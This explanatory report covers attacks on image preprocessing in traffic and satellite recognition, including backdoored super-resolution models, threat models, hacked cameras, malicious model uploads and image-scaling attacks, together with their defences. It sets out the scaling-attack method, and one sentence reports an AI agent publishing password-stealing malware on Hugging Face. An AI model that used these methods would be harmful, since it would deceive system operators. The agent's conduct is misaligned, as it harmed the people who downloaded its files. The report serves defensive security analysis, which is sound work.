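# Security of image preprocessing in traffic monitoring and satellite reconnaissance

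## How traffic and satellite images reach an automatic recogniser

Traffic authorities, toll operators and intelligence agencies collect far more images than people can look through, so they use software to examine many of them. A program that identifies what is in an image is called a recogniser. Some recognisers are classifiers, which give a whole image one label, such as "bus", and others are object detectors, which label individual objects and draw a box around each one. Recognisers rarely receive an image as the sensor recorded it. Preprocessing is everything that happens to the image between the sensor and the recogniser, such as resizing, cloud screening, noise removal or sharpening. Some of these steps are fixed arithmetic, while others use enhancement models, or enhancers, which are trained neural networks that take an image and return a clearer or larger one.

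Every step changes pixel values, and the recogniser receives only the resulting values. A mistake or deliberate change early in the chain can therefore alter the final label even if the recogniser is unchanged.

### A traffic-camera frame

*A Unified Detection Pipeline for Robust Object Detection in Fisheye-Based Traffic Surveillance* (Owor, Asamoah and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete image-processing chain built for a traffic-video contest. The team used 8,000 frames from 35 wide-angle (fisheye) cameras in Hsinchu City, Taiwan. Fisheye lenses cover a whole junction but bend and shrink objects near the edge of the picture.

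A deblurring network comes first and sharpens the smears that moving vehicles leave. The team trained all its recognisers on deblurred frames. On one branch of the system, a second network then performs super-resolution, which means estimating a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one. It turned a frame of 1755 by 1760 pixels into one of 7020 by 7040, sixteen times as many pixels. Ordinary resizing then shrank the result to a standard input size, for example 2520 or 1280 pixels. At the 1280 setting the recogniser gets fewer pixels than the camera delivered, and every one of them has been through the enhancer. (The paper files this step under post-processing, but it runs before detection.)

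Next, the recognisers draw their boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. For one recogniser, the system cuts the frame into overlapping slices so that a distant motorcycle fills more of the input. The system discards boxes with a confidence below 0.571 and merges overlapping boxes from different recognisers by a weighted average. A traffic-control system would count or act on the cars, bikes and pedestrians in the remaining boxes.

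Number plates usually go through additional processing. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) describes a plate reader that ranks ten frames of a vehicle by sharpness, crops the plate from five of them and blends a sixth crop. One super-resolution network enlarges all six crops fourfold. Two text recognisers then vote on each character, and the system leaves a position blank when the vote is too uncertain.

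### A satellite scene

WorldView Legion satellites orbit at 518 km. According to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, the sensor records one black-and-white band with pixels 34 cm wide on the ground and eight colour bands with pixels 1.36 m wide. Each band has 11 bits per pixel, which gives 2,048 brightness levels.

*Imagery Types*, a product guide from Vantor (formerly Maxar), the American company that runs the satellites, lists the corrections applied next. Radiometric correction puts the brightness values on a consistent scale. Sensor and geometric corrections remove distortions caused by the instrument and its position. Orthorectification removes distortions caused by hilly terrain and a slanted view, so that the scene fits a map. To fit the image to the map grid, software computes each new pixel from several old ones, a step called resampling, so the resulting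 pixels are no longer direct measurements.

Pansharpening combines the sharp black-and-white band with the coarse colour bands. One colour pixel covers sixteen black-and-white ones, so the colour of a small object in the finished picture is an estimate. Sellers may also correct for haze and apply a colour curve. UP42's *Pléiades Neo*, a catalogue page for a comparable Airbus satellite family, recommends the version with both steps for car detection. A cloud mask can mark parts of the scene as unusable. A customer can then order an enhanced version in which four 15 cm pixels replace each 30 cm pixel.

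The scene is still too large for a recogniser, so software cuts it into tiles, typically a few hundred pixels across. The recogniser labels each tile separately, and software then marks the results on the map as labelled boxes, for example six fighters and a tanker. An analyst may look only at these boxes without checking the original pixels.

### What super-resolution has to supply

Here, *y* is the incoming image, *M* is the enhancer and *f* is the recogniser. The enhancer's output is *M(y)*, and the reported label is *f(M(y))*. If several preprocessing steps run in a row, *M* can stand for whichever one is being discussed.

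Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, give the usual formula for the problem that *M* has to solve:

$$y = Ax + \text{noise}$$

Here *x* is the sharp image that a better camera would have taken, and *A* is the operation that blurs it and reduces the number of pixels. Super-resolution tries to recover *x* from *y*, but infinitely many images *x* fit the same *y*.

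A tiny case makes this concrete. Suppose *A* replaces each 2×2 block with its average, on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and ignore the noise. Two possible blocks are

$$\begin{pmatrix}180 & 20\\ 20 & 180\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}20 & 180\\ 180 & 20\end{pmatrix}$$

The bright diagonal runs down to the right in one block and up to the right in the other. The four brightness values in each block add up to 400, so the camera records the same average, 100, for both. If brightness is measured in whole levels, 8,752,741 different blocks have this average.

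In real images the blur spreads light across neighbouring pixels, which rules out some combinations of pixel values. But enlarging an image *L* times in each direction still leaves *L*² unknown pixels for each measured one, which means 4 at twofold enlargement and 16 at the fourfold enlargement of the Hsinchu frames. Unlike enlarging a single frame, combining several frames of the same moving car adds real measurements.

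An enhancer fills the gap with regularities from its training images. Training uses many pairs of low- and high-resolution pictures and adjusts the enhancer's parameters until its outputs resemble the sharp versions. *Hallucination Score* (2025) explains that an enhancer's behaviour when several answers fit depends on its type. A plain regression network tends towards the average of the plausible answers, which makes its results blurry. If the two diagonals are equally likely, their average is a flat grey block of 100s. A generative network produces one plausible answer, so its result is sharp but may be the wrong diagonal.

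Sellers of enhanced imagery know this limit. GXP's *Deducing high resolution satellite images* (2022), a technical paper on BAE Systems' image-analysis software, acknowledges that image-processing algorithms "cannot create new information" but recommends super-resolution for both manual and automatic analysis.

### Why operators accept it

Recognition often improves after super-resolution, sometimes by a lot. Shermeyer and Van Etten (2019) made an early measurement of this for satellite images in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*. They enlarged WorldView-3 scenes from 30 cm to 15 cm per pixel, using a neural network and a simpler statistical method. Then they trained two detectors, YOLT and SSD, on the original and enhanced versions to find boats, aircraft, trucks and cars. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs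 from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false boxes.

| Detector | Native 30 cm | 15 cm, statistical method | 15 cm, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLT | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SSD | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The authors summarise this as a gain of 13 to 36%. Secondary accounts differ, probably because the preprint's abstract (Shermeyer and Van Etten, 2018) gives 16 to 20%.

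The YOLT gain is 1.7 standard deviations, so it could be partly luck. At 120 cm per pixel and coarser, enhancement barely changed YOLT's score (by between −0.02 and +0.04). No satellite took native 15 cm images at the time, so nobody could check the added detail against a real image. The detection results compared enhanced images with native ones, not with native images that had simply been enlarged. Some of the benefit may therefore come from size alone, because cars were only about ten pixels long at 30 cm and detection improved markedly for objects above roughly twenty pixels.

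In *Training Set Effect on Super Resolution for Automated Target Recognition*, Ciolino, Noever and colleagues (2019) found that a ready-trained detector did worse on enhanced satellite images of ships in Californian bays. On the raw images, 66% of its detections were really ships. The figure was 38% on the best of five super-resolved versions and 26% on images that the team had only enlarged, so the detector's sensitivity to scale explains at least part of the fall. This result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Shermeyer and Van Etten, who retrained their detectors on enhanced images, which Ciolino and colleagues did not do. Enhancement seems to help when the recogniser has been trained on the enhancer's output, but the operator then cannot switch the enhancer off and expect the same accuracy.

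The satellite industry has since made 15 cm enhancement a standard product, and its marketing shows that reconnaissance is among the intended uses. UP42, an online marketplace for satellite images, sells it for WorldView Legion. Airbus' *Better visual rendering for satellite imagery* advertises the Pléiades Neo version as an aid to automated object detection, and Lombard, an Airbus executive, has presented it under the heading "HD15 Enabling Better Automatic Detection", illustrated with labelled F-15 fighters. Vantor's Ghosh (2026), in *Total Clarity from Space to Ground*, advertised "derived 15 cm" imagery on slides of missile sites in China.

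Airbus calls its model "non-generative" and its results artefact-free. The first claim may well be true, and would make conspicuous invented detail less likely. But the model still learned from aerial photographs what fine detail tends to look like, and three of every four output pixels have no measurement of their own.

In a test published by Vantor, *How HD Imagery Improves AI/ML Computer Vision Models* (2022), a detector for solar panels in southern Germany had an F1 score more than 6% higher on enhanced images than on native ones. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real objects found. But the company's staff marked the panels on the enhanced images and copied those marks onto the native ones. Using these marks as the ground truth tilts the comparison in favour of the enhanced images.

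On roads, image enhancement brings the largest gains in reading number plates. For *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) filmed traffic in Curitiba, Brazil, and used the most distant views of each plate as the hard cases. A plate reader got all seven characters right on 2.2% of the distant plates without enhancement and on 29.9% with the best enhancers (figures from the results tables; the abstract's differ slightly). Voting over five frames raised the latter figure to 42.3%. On close-up views, the reader got 85.2% fully right.

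*ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest held a year later with real plates from the same university's camera. The winning team, which had trained the enhancer and the plate reader together, read 82.13% of the plates correctly from five poor frames each. The benefit looks much smaller for whole traffic scenes. When Owor and colleagues added a detector that ran on super-resolved frames, their F1 score rose from 0.6144 to 0.6225, and part of that gain may come from having one more detector in the vote. All these road systems come from contests and benchmarks, so it remains unclear how many working cameras use super-resolution.

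### Attack terms

A perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model err. The attacker replaces *y* with *y* + *δ*, where *δ* is too faint for a person to notice but makes *f(M(y + δ))* differ from *f(M(y))*.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the recogniser labels images from a source class the attacker has chosen, such as buses, as a chosen target class, such as trucks. If an attack on 100 bus images makes the recogniser mislabel 50, including 20 as trucks, its untargeted success rate is 50% and its targeted success rate is 20%. Targeted attacks are harder but can be more useful to the attacker, because a missile launcher labelled as a truck probably won't prompt a second look, as one with an odd label might.

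Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and parameters and can calculate which pixel changes will do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that an attack on it also works on the real one. In a chain, an attacker may be in both positions, with a complete copy of a public enhancer but no knowledge of the recogniser behind it.

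### Image-quality scores

Three scores dominate the testing of enhancers, and each compares an output with a reference image.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the mean squared difference (MSE) between corresponding pixels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. In the diagonal example, the flat grey block is off by 80 levels at every pixel, which gives 10.1 dB. The wrong diagonal is off by 160 levels at every pixel, which gives 4.0 dB.

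SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images by average brightness, contrast and pattern; identical images score 1. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both images to a trained network and measures how much its internal responses differ. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more alike, and it tends to match human impressions better than PSNR does.

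None of the three can be used on live images, because they require a sharp reference, and an operator who had one would not need the enhancer. They show only how a model behaves on a test set.

### Why the chain is exposed

An enhancer adds detail that the sensor never measured, so new detail is not a sign of tampering. Researchers call false detail hallucination, and it occurs even in models that nobody has tampered with. *Hallucination Score*, which deals with ordinary photographs, describes cases in which hallucination completely changes the meaning of a picture. *GLYPH-SR* (2025) describes enhancers that produce sharp but incorrect characters in street-scene text. For a plate reader, a sharp wrong character is worse than a blurred one because nothing in the image shows that it may be wrong.

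The quality scores do little to catch this. They average over the whole image, and *GLYPH-SR* notes that text often covers well under 1% of it. If a traffic frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains a plate of 100 by 40, and every pixel of the plate is wrong by 80 levels while all the others are perfect, the PSNR is still 37 dB. That is in the middle of the 30 to 45 dB that Shermeyer and Van Etten's untampered neural enhancer scored on satellite images. Scores that need no reference image don't help either, because they measure how good the detail looks, not whether it is true. *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution* (2025) also found that existing evaluation methods miss much hallucinated content, so it collected human ratings of how faithful the outputs of several enhancers are.

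One enhancer can also feed several recognisers. The plate system with two text readers takes a vote because different models seldom make the same mistake independently. But both readers receive crops from a single super-resolution network, and if that network turns a 3 into an 8, both will probably read an 8. A vote over five frames has the same weakness when one enhancer has processed all five. In the Hsinchu system, most detectors bypass super-resolution, but all of them depend on one deblurring network. A 15 cm satellite product goes to many customers, so their recognisers all depend on one company's enhancement, even if they have nothing else in common.

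People who run an enhancer often did not train it. Real-ESRGAN, a free super-resolution model, has more than 34,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *TGIF2* (2026). Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, note that practitioners routinely download ready-trained models or pay others to adapt them. In experiments at Oak Ridge, they showed that an enhancer altered during training can mislead a recogniser even when the incoming images are unchanged. Buyers of finished 15 cm imagery are further removed from training, because the enhancer is proprietary and they receive only its output.

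## Who could tamper with preprocessing, and where

Besides altering the enhancer, an attacker could repaint a vehicle, break into a roadside camera or bribe a technician. Security engineers compare such possibilities using threat models, which are descriptions of what an attacker wants, knows and can access.

Reid and colleagues at Oak Ridge distinguish attacks on the input image, the training data and the published model. The table adds the other places where an attacker could reach a traffic or satellite system.

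| Point of access | What the attacker must know | Access needed during operation? | Does the effect persist? | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scene itself (paint, covers, decoys) | Roughly what the recogniser responds to | Yes, to the object but not to any computer | As long as the disguise stays in place | An army hiding vehicles; a driver altering a number plate |
| Transmission link | The data format and a way past any encryption | Yes, throughout | No, though stored images stay altered | A state; on roadside networks, also a skilled criminal |
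| Roadside or onboard computer | The device's software and a weakness in it | Once, to get in; altered software then runs by itself | Until someone installs clean software | A state, a criminal group, a maintenance firm or a parts supplier |
| Submitted image file | The resizing method or enhancer, preferably in full | Yes, for every attacked image | No, it affects only that file | Anyone whose images the system accepts |
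| Training data | Which data the developer will use, and roughly how | No, unless a pattern in the live image has to set the attack off | Until the developer retrains on clean data | A contributor to a public dataset; a labelling contractor |
| Published model | How to train an enhancer, and a recogniser close to the operator's | No | In every copy, until the operator replaces it | The supplier; anyone who can upload a model or take over a supplier's account |
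| The operator's own staff | Often they know everything already | They have it through their work | Depends on what they change | An employee or contractor acting for money, under threat or for a foreign state |

The exception in the training-data row concerns backdoors, which are behaviours hidden in a model during training and activated by an input pattern called a trigger. An attacker who uses a backdoor still has to get the trigger into the live image.

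These routes can also be combined. An intruder who has ten minutes of access to a roadside computer can replace its image enhancer with a rigged one, and the effect lasts long after the intruder leaves.

Reid and colleagues argue that a rigged model is a more realistic threat than tampering with images inside a working system, because attackers often lack the access that such tampering requires. But an attacker who rigs a model has to know more about the recogniser. In the Oak Ridge experiments, the attacker had white-box access to the recogniser and trained the enhancer against it. A stranger who uploads an enhancer to a public website can't know which recogniser will run behind it, and at best has grey-box knowledge, such as the recogniser's general design but not its parameters. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues tested only one type of recogniser and left open whether the attack works on others.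 An insider would not need to guess which recogniser is used, and a stranger may still guess well if the operator has adapted a popular public model.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker can hide an object from a detector, so that no box appears around it or the box's confidence falls below the system's cutoff. Relabelling leaves the box in place and changes the class. A classifier always returns some label, so hiding an object from it amounts to relabelling. An attacker can also invent an object, for instance to make an analyst believe that aircraft have moved to an empty airfield, or degrade everything so that the recogniser becomes useless for a while.

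Relabelling is often the least conspicuous of these. If a junction camera misses ten lorries, its vehicle count is ten too low, and a sensor in the road surface might expose the gap. If it records the lorries as buses, the total is still right.

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed also has a strong reason to attack only one class. Reid and colleagues showed this with ordinary photographs. They first trained an enhancer to add a perturbation that fools the recogniser on almost any image, which cut the recogniser's accuracy from 90% to 62%. Anyone who tested the system on labelled images would notice this drop, and the operator might then stop using the enhancer. They then trained an enhancer that targeted only war planes, making the recogniser mistake them for trailer trucks. In the stronger version of this attack, accuracy on war planes fell from 82% to 10%, while accuracy over all 43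 classes fell only from 87.3% to 84.6%. Part of that small drop may come from super-resolution itself, because the comparison was with the original sharp photographs.

An attack on a single class can be hard to notice in overall accuracy. When 43 classes are equally common in a test, total failure in one of them lowers the average by at most 2.3 percentage points. Classes are less evenly distributed in real traffic. If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, an enhancer that turns every ambulance into a van lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Separate scores for each class would expose the problem, but only if the test set includes enough ambulances.

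Narrow errors are harder to produce than broad ones. When Reid and colleagues tried to stop the recogniser from reporting one chosen class, accuracy on the other classes collapsed as well. The strong version of the war-plane attack visibly distorted the planes' colours, so a person looking at the pictures could have noticed a problem that the average score did not show.

Some attackers do not need to stay hidden. Someone who wants to get a convoy past a row of cameras may need to disrupt monitoring for only an hour, so a broad failure is enough.

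### Hacked street cameras

Attackers have broken into street cameras. In March 2026, the Associated Press' *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent. Israel hacked it* reported that Israel used Tehran's cameras to track Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before killing him on 28 February. A person briefed on the operation told the agency that Israel had hacked almost all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending their data to servers in Israel. This person and an intelligence official said that at least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound.

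Both sources were anonymous, and only one of them made the claim about "almost all" cameras. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond. Other evidence also suggests that cameras in Iran were compromised. In 2022 a group said it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran, and it published footage and internal data. In September 2025 a senior Iranian politician, Mahmoud Nabavian, complained publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at Iran's intersections.

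Israel has had the same problem. In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Video cameras are everywhere—and now they are being hacked for war* reported that groups linked to Iran had hacked more than 250 sensitive Israeli cameras that year, including number-plate readers. The figure came from Israel's National Cyber Directorate. A Russian-language Israeli report, NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026), gives the period as April 2025 to April 2026. It says specialists suspect a hostile state but have not established who organised the attacks.

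The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* reports that Yossi Karadi, the directorate's head, said Iran had used parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis during the June 2025 war. Iranian operatives had also gained access to a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before a missile struck the institute. NEWSru.co.il notes that there is no proof the footage guided the missile.

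These cases show attackers watching through cameras. None of them shows an attacker altering images.

To deceive a recogniser, an attacker has to change the video before the recogniser receives it, without a visible interruption. Spying requires only a copy of the video, and some of the spying did not even require a break-in. According to an advisory by Western intelligence agencies, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Iranian hackers hijacking home security cameras to spy within Israel*, Russian actors tracked shipments partly through legitimate municipal traffic-camera services. Access to a public feed does not let anyone change what the traffic authority sees.

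An attacker who controls a camera may also be able to tamper with its preprocessing. The Wall Street Journal reports that an Israeli poultry farmer found the app for the webcam outside a chicken coop had switched to Arabic. Israel's cyber directorate established that hackers had taken over the camera, which overlooked troop movements near the Lebanese border. It is unknown whether they could also have replaced its video. They had little reason to try, since spies want accurate pictures and tampering could have drawn attention to the camera.

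The Wall Street Journal checked the footage it reviewed for digital manipulation. The purpose was to authenticate the recordings, many of which hackers had published, so the check provides little evidence about what the cameras' owners received.

Attackers can often get into cameras easily. Paul Marrapese, a security engineer, told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 had found nearly 3 million unprotected camera feeds worldwide. Many owners never install updates or set a proper password. The count includes all kinds of cameras, and traffic authorities may protect theirs better. Even a government network sealed off from the internet is vulnerable to a single disloyal insider.

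For roads, all this weakens the Oak Ridge argument about realism. Attackers have repeatedly gained access to working cameras, including number-plate readers, so using a rigged model isn't obviously their easiest route.

### Satellites and their ground stations

A satellite's computer is much harder to reach than a camera on a pole. In *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for CubeSat Missions*, Shelby (2026) rated 42 weaknesses of CubeSats, small satellites built from 10 cm cubes, on a severity scale that runs to 10. The average was 8.2 for ground stations, 8.0 for communications and 6.9 for the onboard computer. Ground networks and radio links score worse because attackers can reach them from Earth. Many CubeSats also use old radio protocols without strong authentication, so attackers could realistically spoof a link by sending false signals that pass as genuine.

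The scores come from published literature and expert judgement, because the law rules out trial attacks on working satellites. CubeSats are also cheap, and their computers run on very little power, so the scores are a poor guide to a WorldView Legion satellite or a military one. The ranking probably applies more widely, and it suggests that an attacker would look first at the ground station and the seller's processing centre, where correction, pansharpening and enhancement can all run on ordinary computers.

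### Malicious files in model repositories

Attackers have also placed malicious files in public model repositories, though they affect only a tiny share of models. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three platforms between March and May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models they scanned there. They also cite an earlier study that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

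Their scanner runs each model and checks for harmful actions on the computer, such as opening a connection to an outsider. One of the 41 gave its author remote control of the victim's machine. It went undetected for three days, and users had downloaded it 108 times. But an enhancer that makes missile launchers look like trucks to a recogniser would pass the scan, because it only calculates pixels. Scans of this kind therefore cannot show how many models with altered behaviour are in circulation.

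Other known cases follow the same pattern of hidden code:

- HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that stole passwords. It topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a number that its makers had almost certainly inflated. Popularity is thus poor evidence that a model is genuine.
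- heise online's *Hugging Face* covers the "nullifAI" models, which let outsiders run commands on infected computers.
- In November 2026 an AI agent published a supposed language model whose files were a password stealer, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts. Hugging Face disabled the agent's 13 repositories the same day.

The security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two of them began every reply with a command that installed spying software. The attacker did this by editing a small script that accompanies the model, not the weights (the parameters the model learned in training).

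Only one of these incidents involved image enhancers. ComfyUI is a program for generating and editing images, and users can extend it with add-ons from a public registry. ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* reports that someone published two malicious add-ons under names like "Upscaler-4K". Users downloaded them 790 times before the registry banned them on 21 October 2025 (the report's summary gives the year as 2024, but its detailed timeline gives 2025). The report does not describe what the malware did, and it mentions no altered enhancement model. The publisher may have used the promise of sharper pictures only to attract downloads.

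In another incident, two versions of Ultralytics, a widely used recognition package, secretly installed a cryptocurrency miner, as ComfyUI warned its users. The Oak Ridge team used recognisers from this package. The package also resizes images before recognition, and someone with the same access could have altered that step instead.

SafeTensors, a file format that stores a model's parameters without any program code, stops hidden code from running when a user opens the file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that the format does not protect against harmful behaviour in the parameters themselves. The same survey finds that few developers have adopted model signing so far.

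The camera investigations, repository scans and Oak Ridge papers report no confirmed attack on the preprocessing of a working traffic or reconnaissance system. In September 2026, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, still called this route "largely unexplored" and were testing it on ordinary photographs. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake and an intelligence agency that discovered such an attack might well keep it secret. But most criminals have little to gain from one. They can sell stolen passwords at once, whereas a rigged enhancer is useful only to someone who cares how a particular recogniser labels particular objects, such as an army hiding launchers.

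## Attacks on image resizing

Many recognisers accept images of only one size, often between 200 and 300 pixels a side, so software has to shrink anything larger. The smaller version normally looks the same to a person, but common shrinking methods ignore most of the original pixels. An attacker who changes only the pixels these methods use can make a photograph of a sheep turn into a wolf when the software shrinks it. A person who checks only the full-size file does not see the image that the recogniser receives.

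### How the hidden image appears

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and drops the rest. When it shrinks an image from 4×4 to 2×2 pixels, it reads 4 of the 16. Suppose that it copies the top-left pixel of each block, and that an attacker darkens two of those pixels in an evenly bright image:

$$\begin{pmatrix}20&180&180&180\\180&180&180&180\\180&180&20&180\\180&180&180&180\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}20&180\\180&20\end{pmatrix}$$

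When nearest-neighbour scaling halves an image's width and height, it keeps one pixel in four, so an attacker can change half of the result by changing an eighth of the original. This imbalance grows with the square of the shrinking ratio. Scaling from 2,240 to 224 pixels a side keeps 1 pixel in 100, so about 50,000 scattered pixels out of 5 million determine everything the recogniser receives. Plain bilinear scaling, a common default, averages the four pixels around each sampling point and so uses 4 in 100.

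To hide a picture well, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the source image whose downscaled version matches a chosen target:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

*S* is the full-size source image, *T* is the small target image and Δ is the change made to *S*. The first expression is the sum of the squared pixel changes. Under the condition, no pixel of the shrunken result may differ from the target by more than a small tolerance ε. All pixels of *S* + Δ must also stay within the normal brightness range.

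Ordinary scaling methods compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, with fixed weights. This makes the attacker's optimization problem convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and standard software can solve it.

The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the output size, but nothing about the recogniser. Making the recogniser more resistant to perturbations doesn't help, because the resized image it receives is a genuine picture of, for example, a wolf, and it labels that picture correctly.

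### Which software was vulnerable

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) described the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*. They tested Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three software frameworks for building recognisers, and found that nearly all the default scaling methods were vulnerable.

They also attacked four commercial image-recognition services by hiding the same image of a sheep in 935 ordinary photographs from the internet, none of which visibly contained one. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every photograph as a sheep or goat with the highest confidence. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The companies had not published their resizing settings, but the team inferred them by submitting test images, and 150 were enough to cover every combination the team considered. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and three said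 they were fixing it.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues explained the cause in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020). Every scaling method slides a window, called a kernel, across the source image and computes one new pixel at each stop. If the stops are further apart than the window is wide, the method skips the pixels in between. With *β* for the shrinking ratio and *σ* for the width of the kernel in pixels, the share *r* of source pixels that the method reads is at most

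$$r\le\frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

where *h* and *v* stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The team read the source code of three widely used image libraries to find their kernel widths. For a tenfold reduction, those widths give the following shares:

| Scaling method | OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 4% | All |
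| Bicubic | 16% | All |
| Lanczos | 64% (OpenCV only) | All |
| Area | All, with equal weight | All, with equal weight |

Most scaling methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow use the same narrow kernel however much the image shrinks. Pillow widens the kernel in proportion to the reduction, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. Its windows also overlap, so an attacker who sets one output pixel also changes the neighbouring output pixels.

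A method's name is a poor guide to its safety, since bilinear scaling is vulnerable in one library and fairly safe in another. The size of the image matters too. As Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, plain bilinear scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow acts like nearest-neighbour scaling when the ratio is an odd whole number, because the sampling point falls on one pixel and the others get no weight. If the output is 224 pixels wide, an attacker who uses an image 2,016 pixels wide instead of 2,240 has to control 1 pixel in 81 instead of 4 in 100.

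The 2020 study tested the attacks on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, with shrinking ratios between 2 and 10. An attack counted as successful if the recogniser's five most likely labels for the shrunken image included the target's class. The attacks almost always succeeded with all three libraries; the lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. Hiding the attacks from people was harder. The team asked 36 people what they could see in the full-size images. The participants missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the ratio exceeded 5, but they always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

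In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, showed how sensitive the attack is to the size of the downscaled image. He hid 1,000 ImageNet photographs in one another so that they would appear when downscaled to 299×299 pixels. A recogniser with that input size classified the hidden picture correctly 86.6% of the time, about as often as it does a normal photograph. A second recogniser, with an input size of 224×224 pixels, never ranked the hidden picture's label first, but its accuracy on the visible picture fell from 71% to 34% because its input included stray pixels from the hidden one.

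Running two recognisers with different input sizes would expose a simple attack, because their labels would disagree. It would not stop a careful attacker, who could choose the image each recogniser receives. Lohn made a single file that showed a sloth at full size, a shark at one recogniser's input size and a boat at the other's.

### Defences that read every pixel

Area scaling divides the image into blocks and replaces each block with its average, so an attacker can no longer control the output by changing a few pixels. If an attacker darkens one pixel to 20 in a 10×10 block of brightness 180, nearest-neighbour scaling outputs 20 when it reads that pixel, while area scaling outputs 178.4. To bring the average down to 20, the attacker has to darken nearly the whole block.

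Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) shows how visible the attacker's changes are. Suppose the hidden picture differs from the visible one by 80 brightness levels everywhere. With nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 10, only one pixel in 100 has to change, and the PSNR between the attacked image and the original is 30 dB. With area scaling, every pixel has to change, and the PSNR drops to 10 dB.

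Quiring, Klein and colleagues got similar results when they designed attacks against area scaling. The attacks always produced the target label, but the average PSNR was only 8.6 dB for one version and 6.7 dB for the other, and the hidden picture was visible in every image. Choosing a source image that already resembled the target raised the averages to 16 and 12 dB, still far too low to hide the target.

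Averaging can blur fine detail, and traces of the attack remain in the result, so the recogniser doesn't always recover the right label. The team therefore also built a reconstruction filter that runs before a vulnerable scaling method. It identifies the pixels the method will read and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours the method will also read. The median is the middle value, so a few extreme pixels have little effect on it.

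The filter stopped every standard attack and restored the original label in at least 99.6% of cases. On untouched photographs, the label stayed the same at least 98.9% of the time. A faster version, which picks a random neighbour instead of the median, restored 88% to 98% of labels, depending on the library and scaling method.

The researchers then attacked their own filter with full knowledge of how it works. To control a median, an attacker has to change up to half of the pixels in the surrounding window. The median filter blocked the attack until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left obvious marks. In a second viewing test, people noticed the hidden picture in the vast majority of cases.

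Filtering adds little processing time, since the filters ran almost ten times faster than the recogniser that follows them. Lohn tested antialiasing, an option that makes the scaling method average over a wider area, and found that it reduced recognition of the hidden pictures to chance level. It also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about two percentage points and made shrinking a very large image much slower.

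### Hiding a perturbation instead of a picture

These defences were built to stop an attacker from hiding a whole picture inside another image. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) used the same weakness to hide a small perturbation, so the shrunken image still looks like the original to a person. The attacker could see only the labels that the system returned, and searched for a suitable perturbation by submitting many slightly different images.

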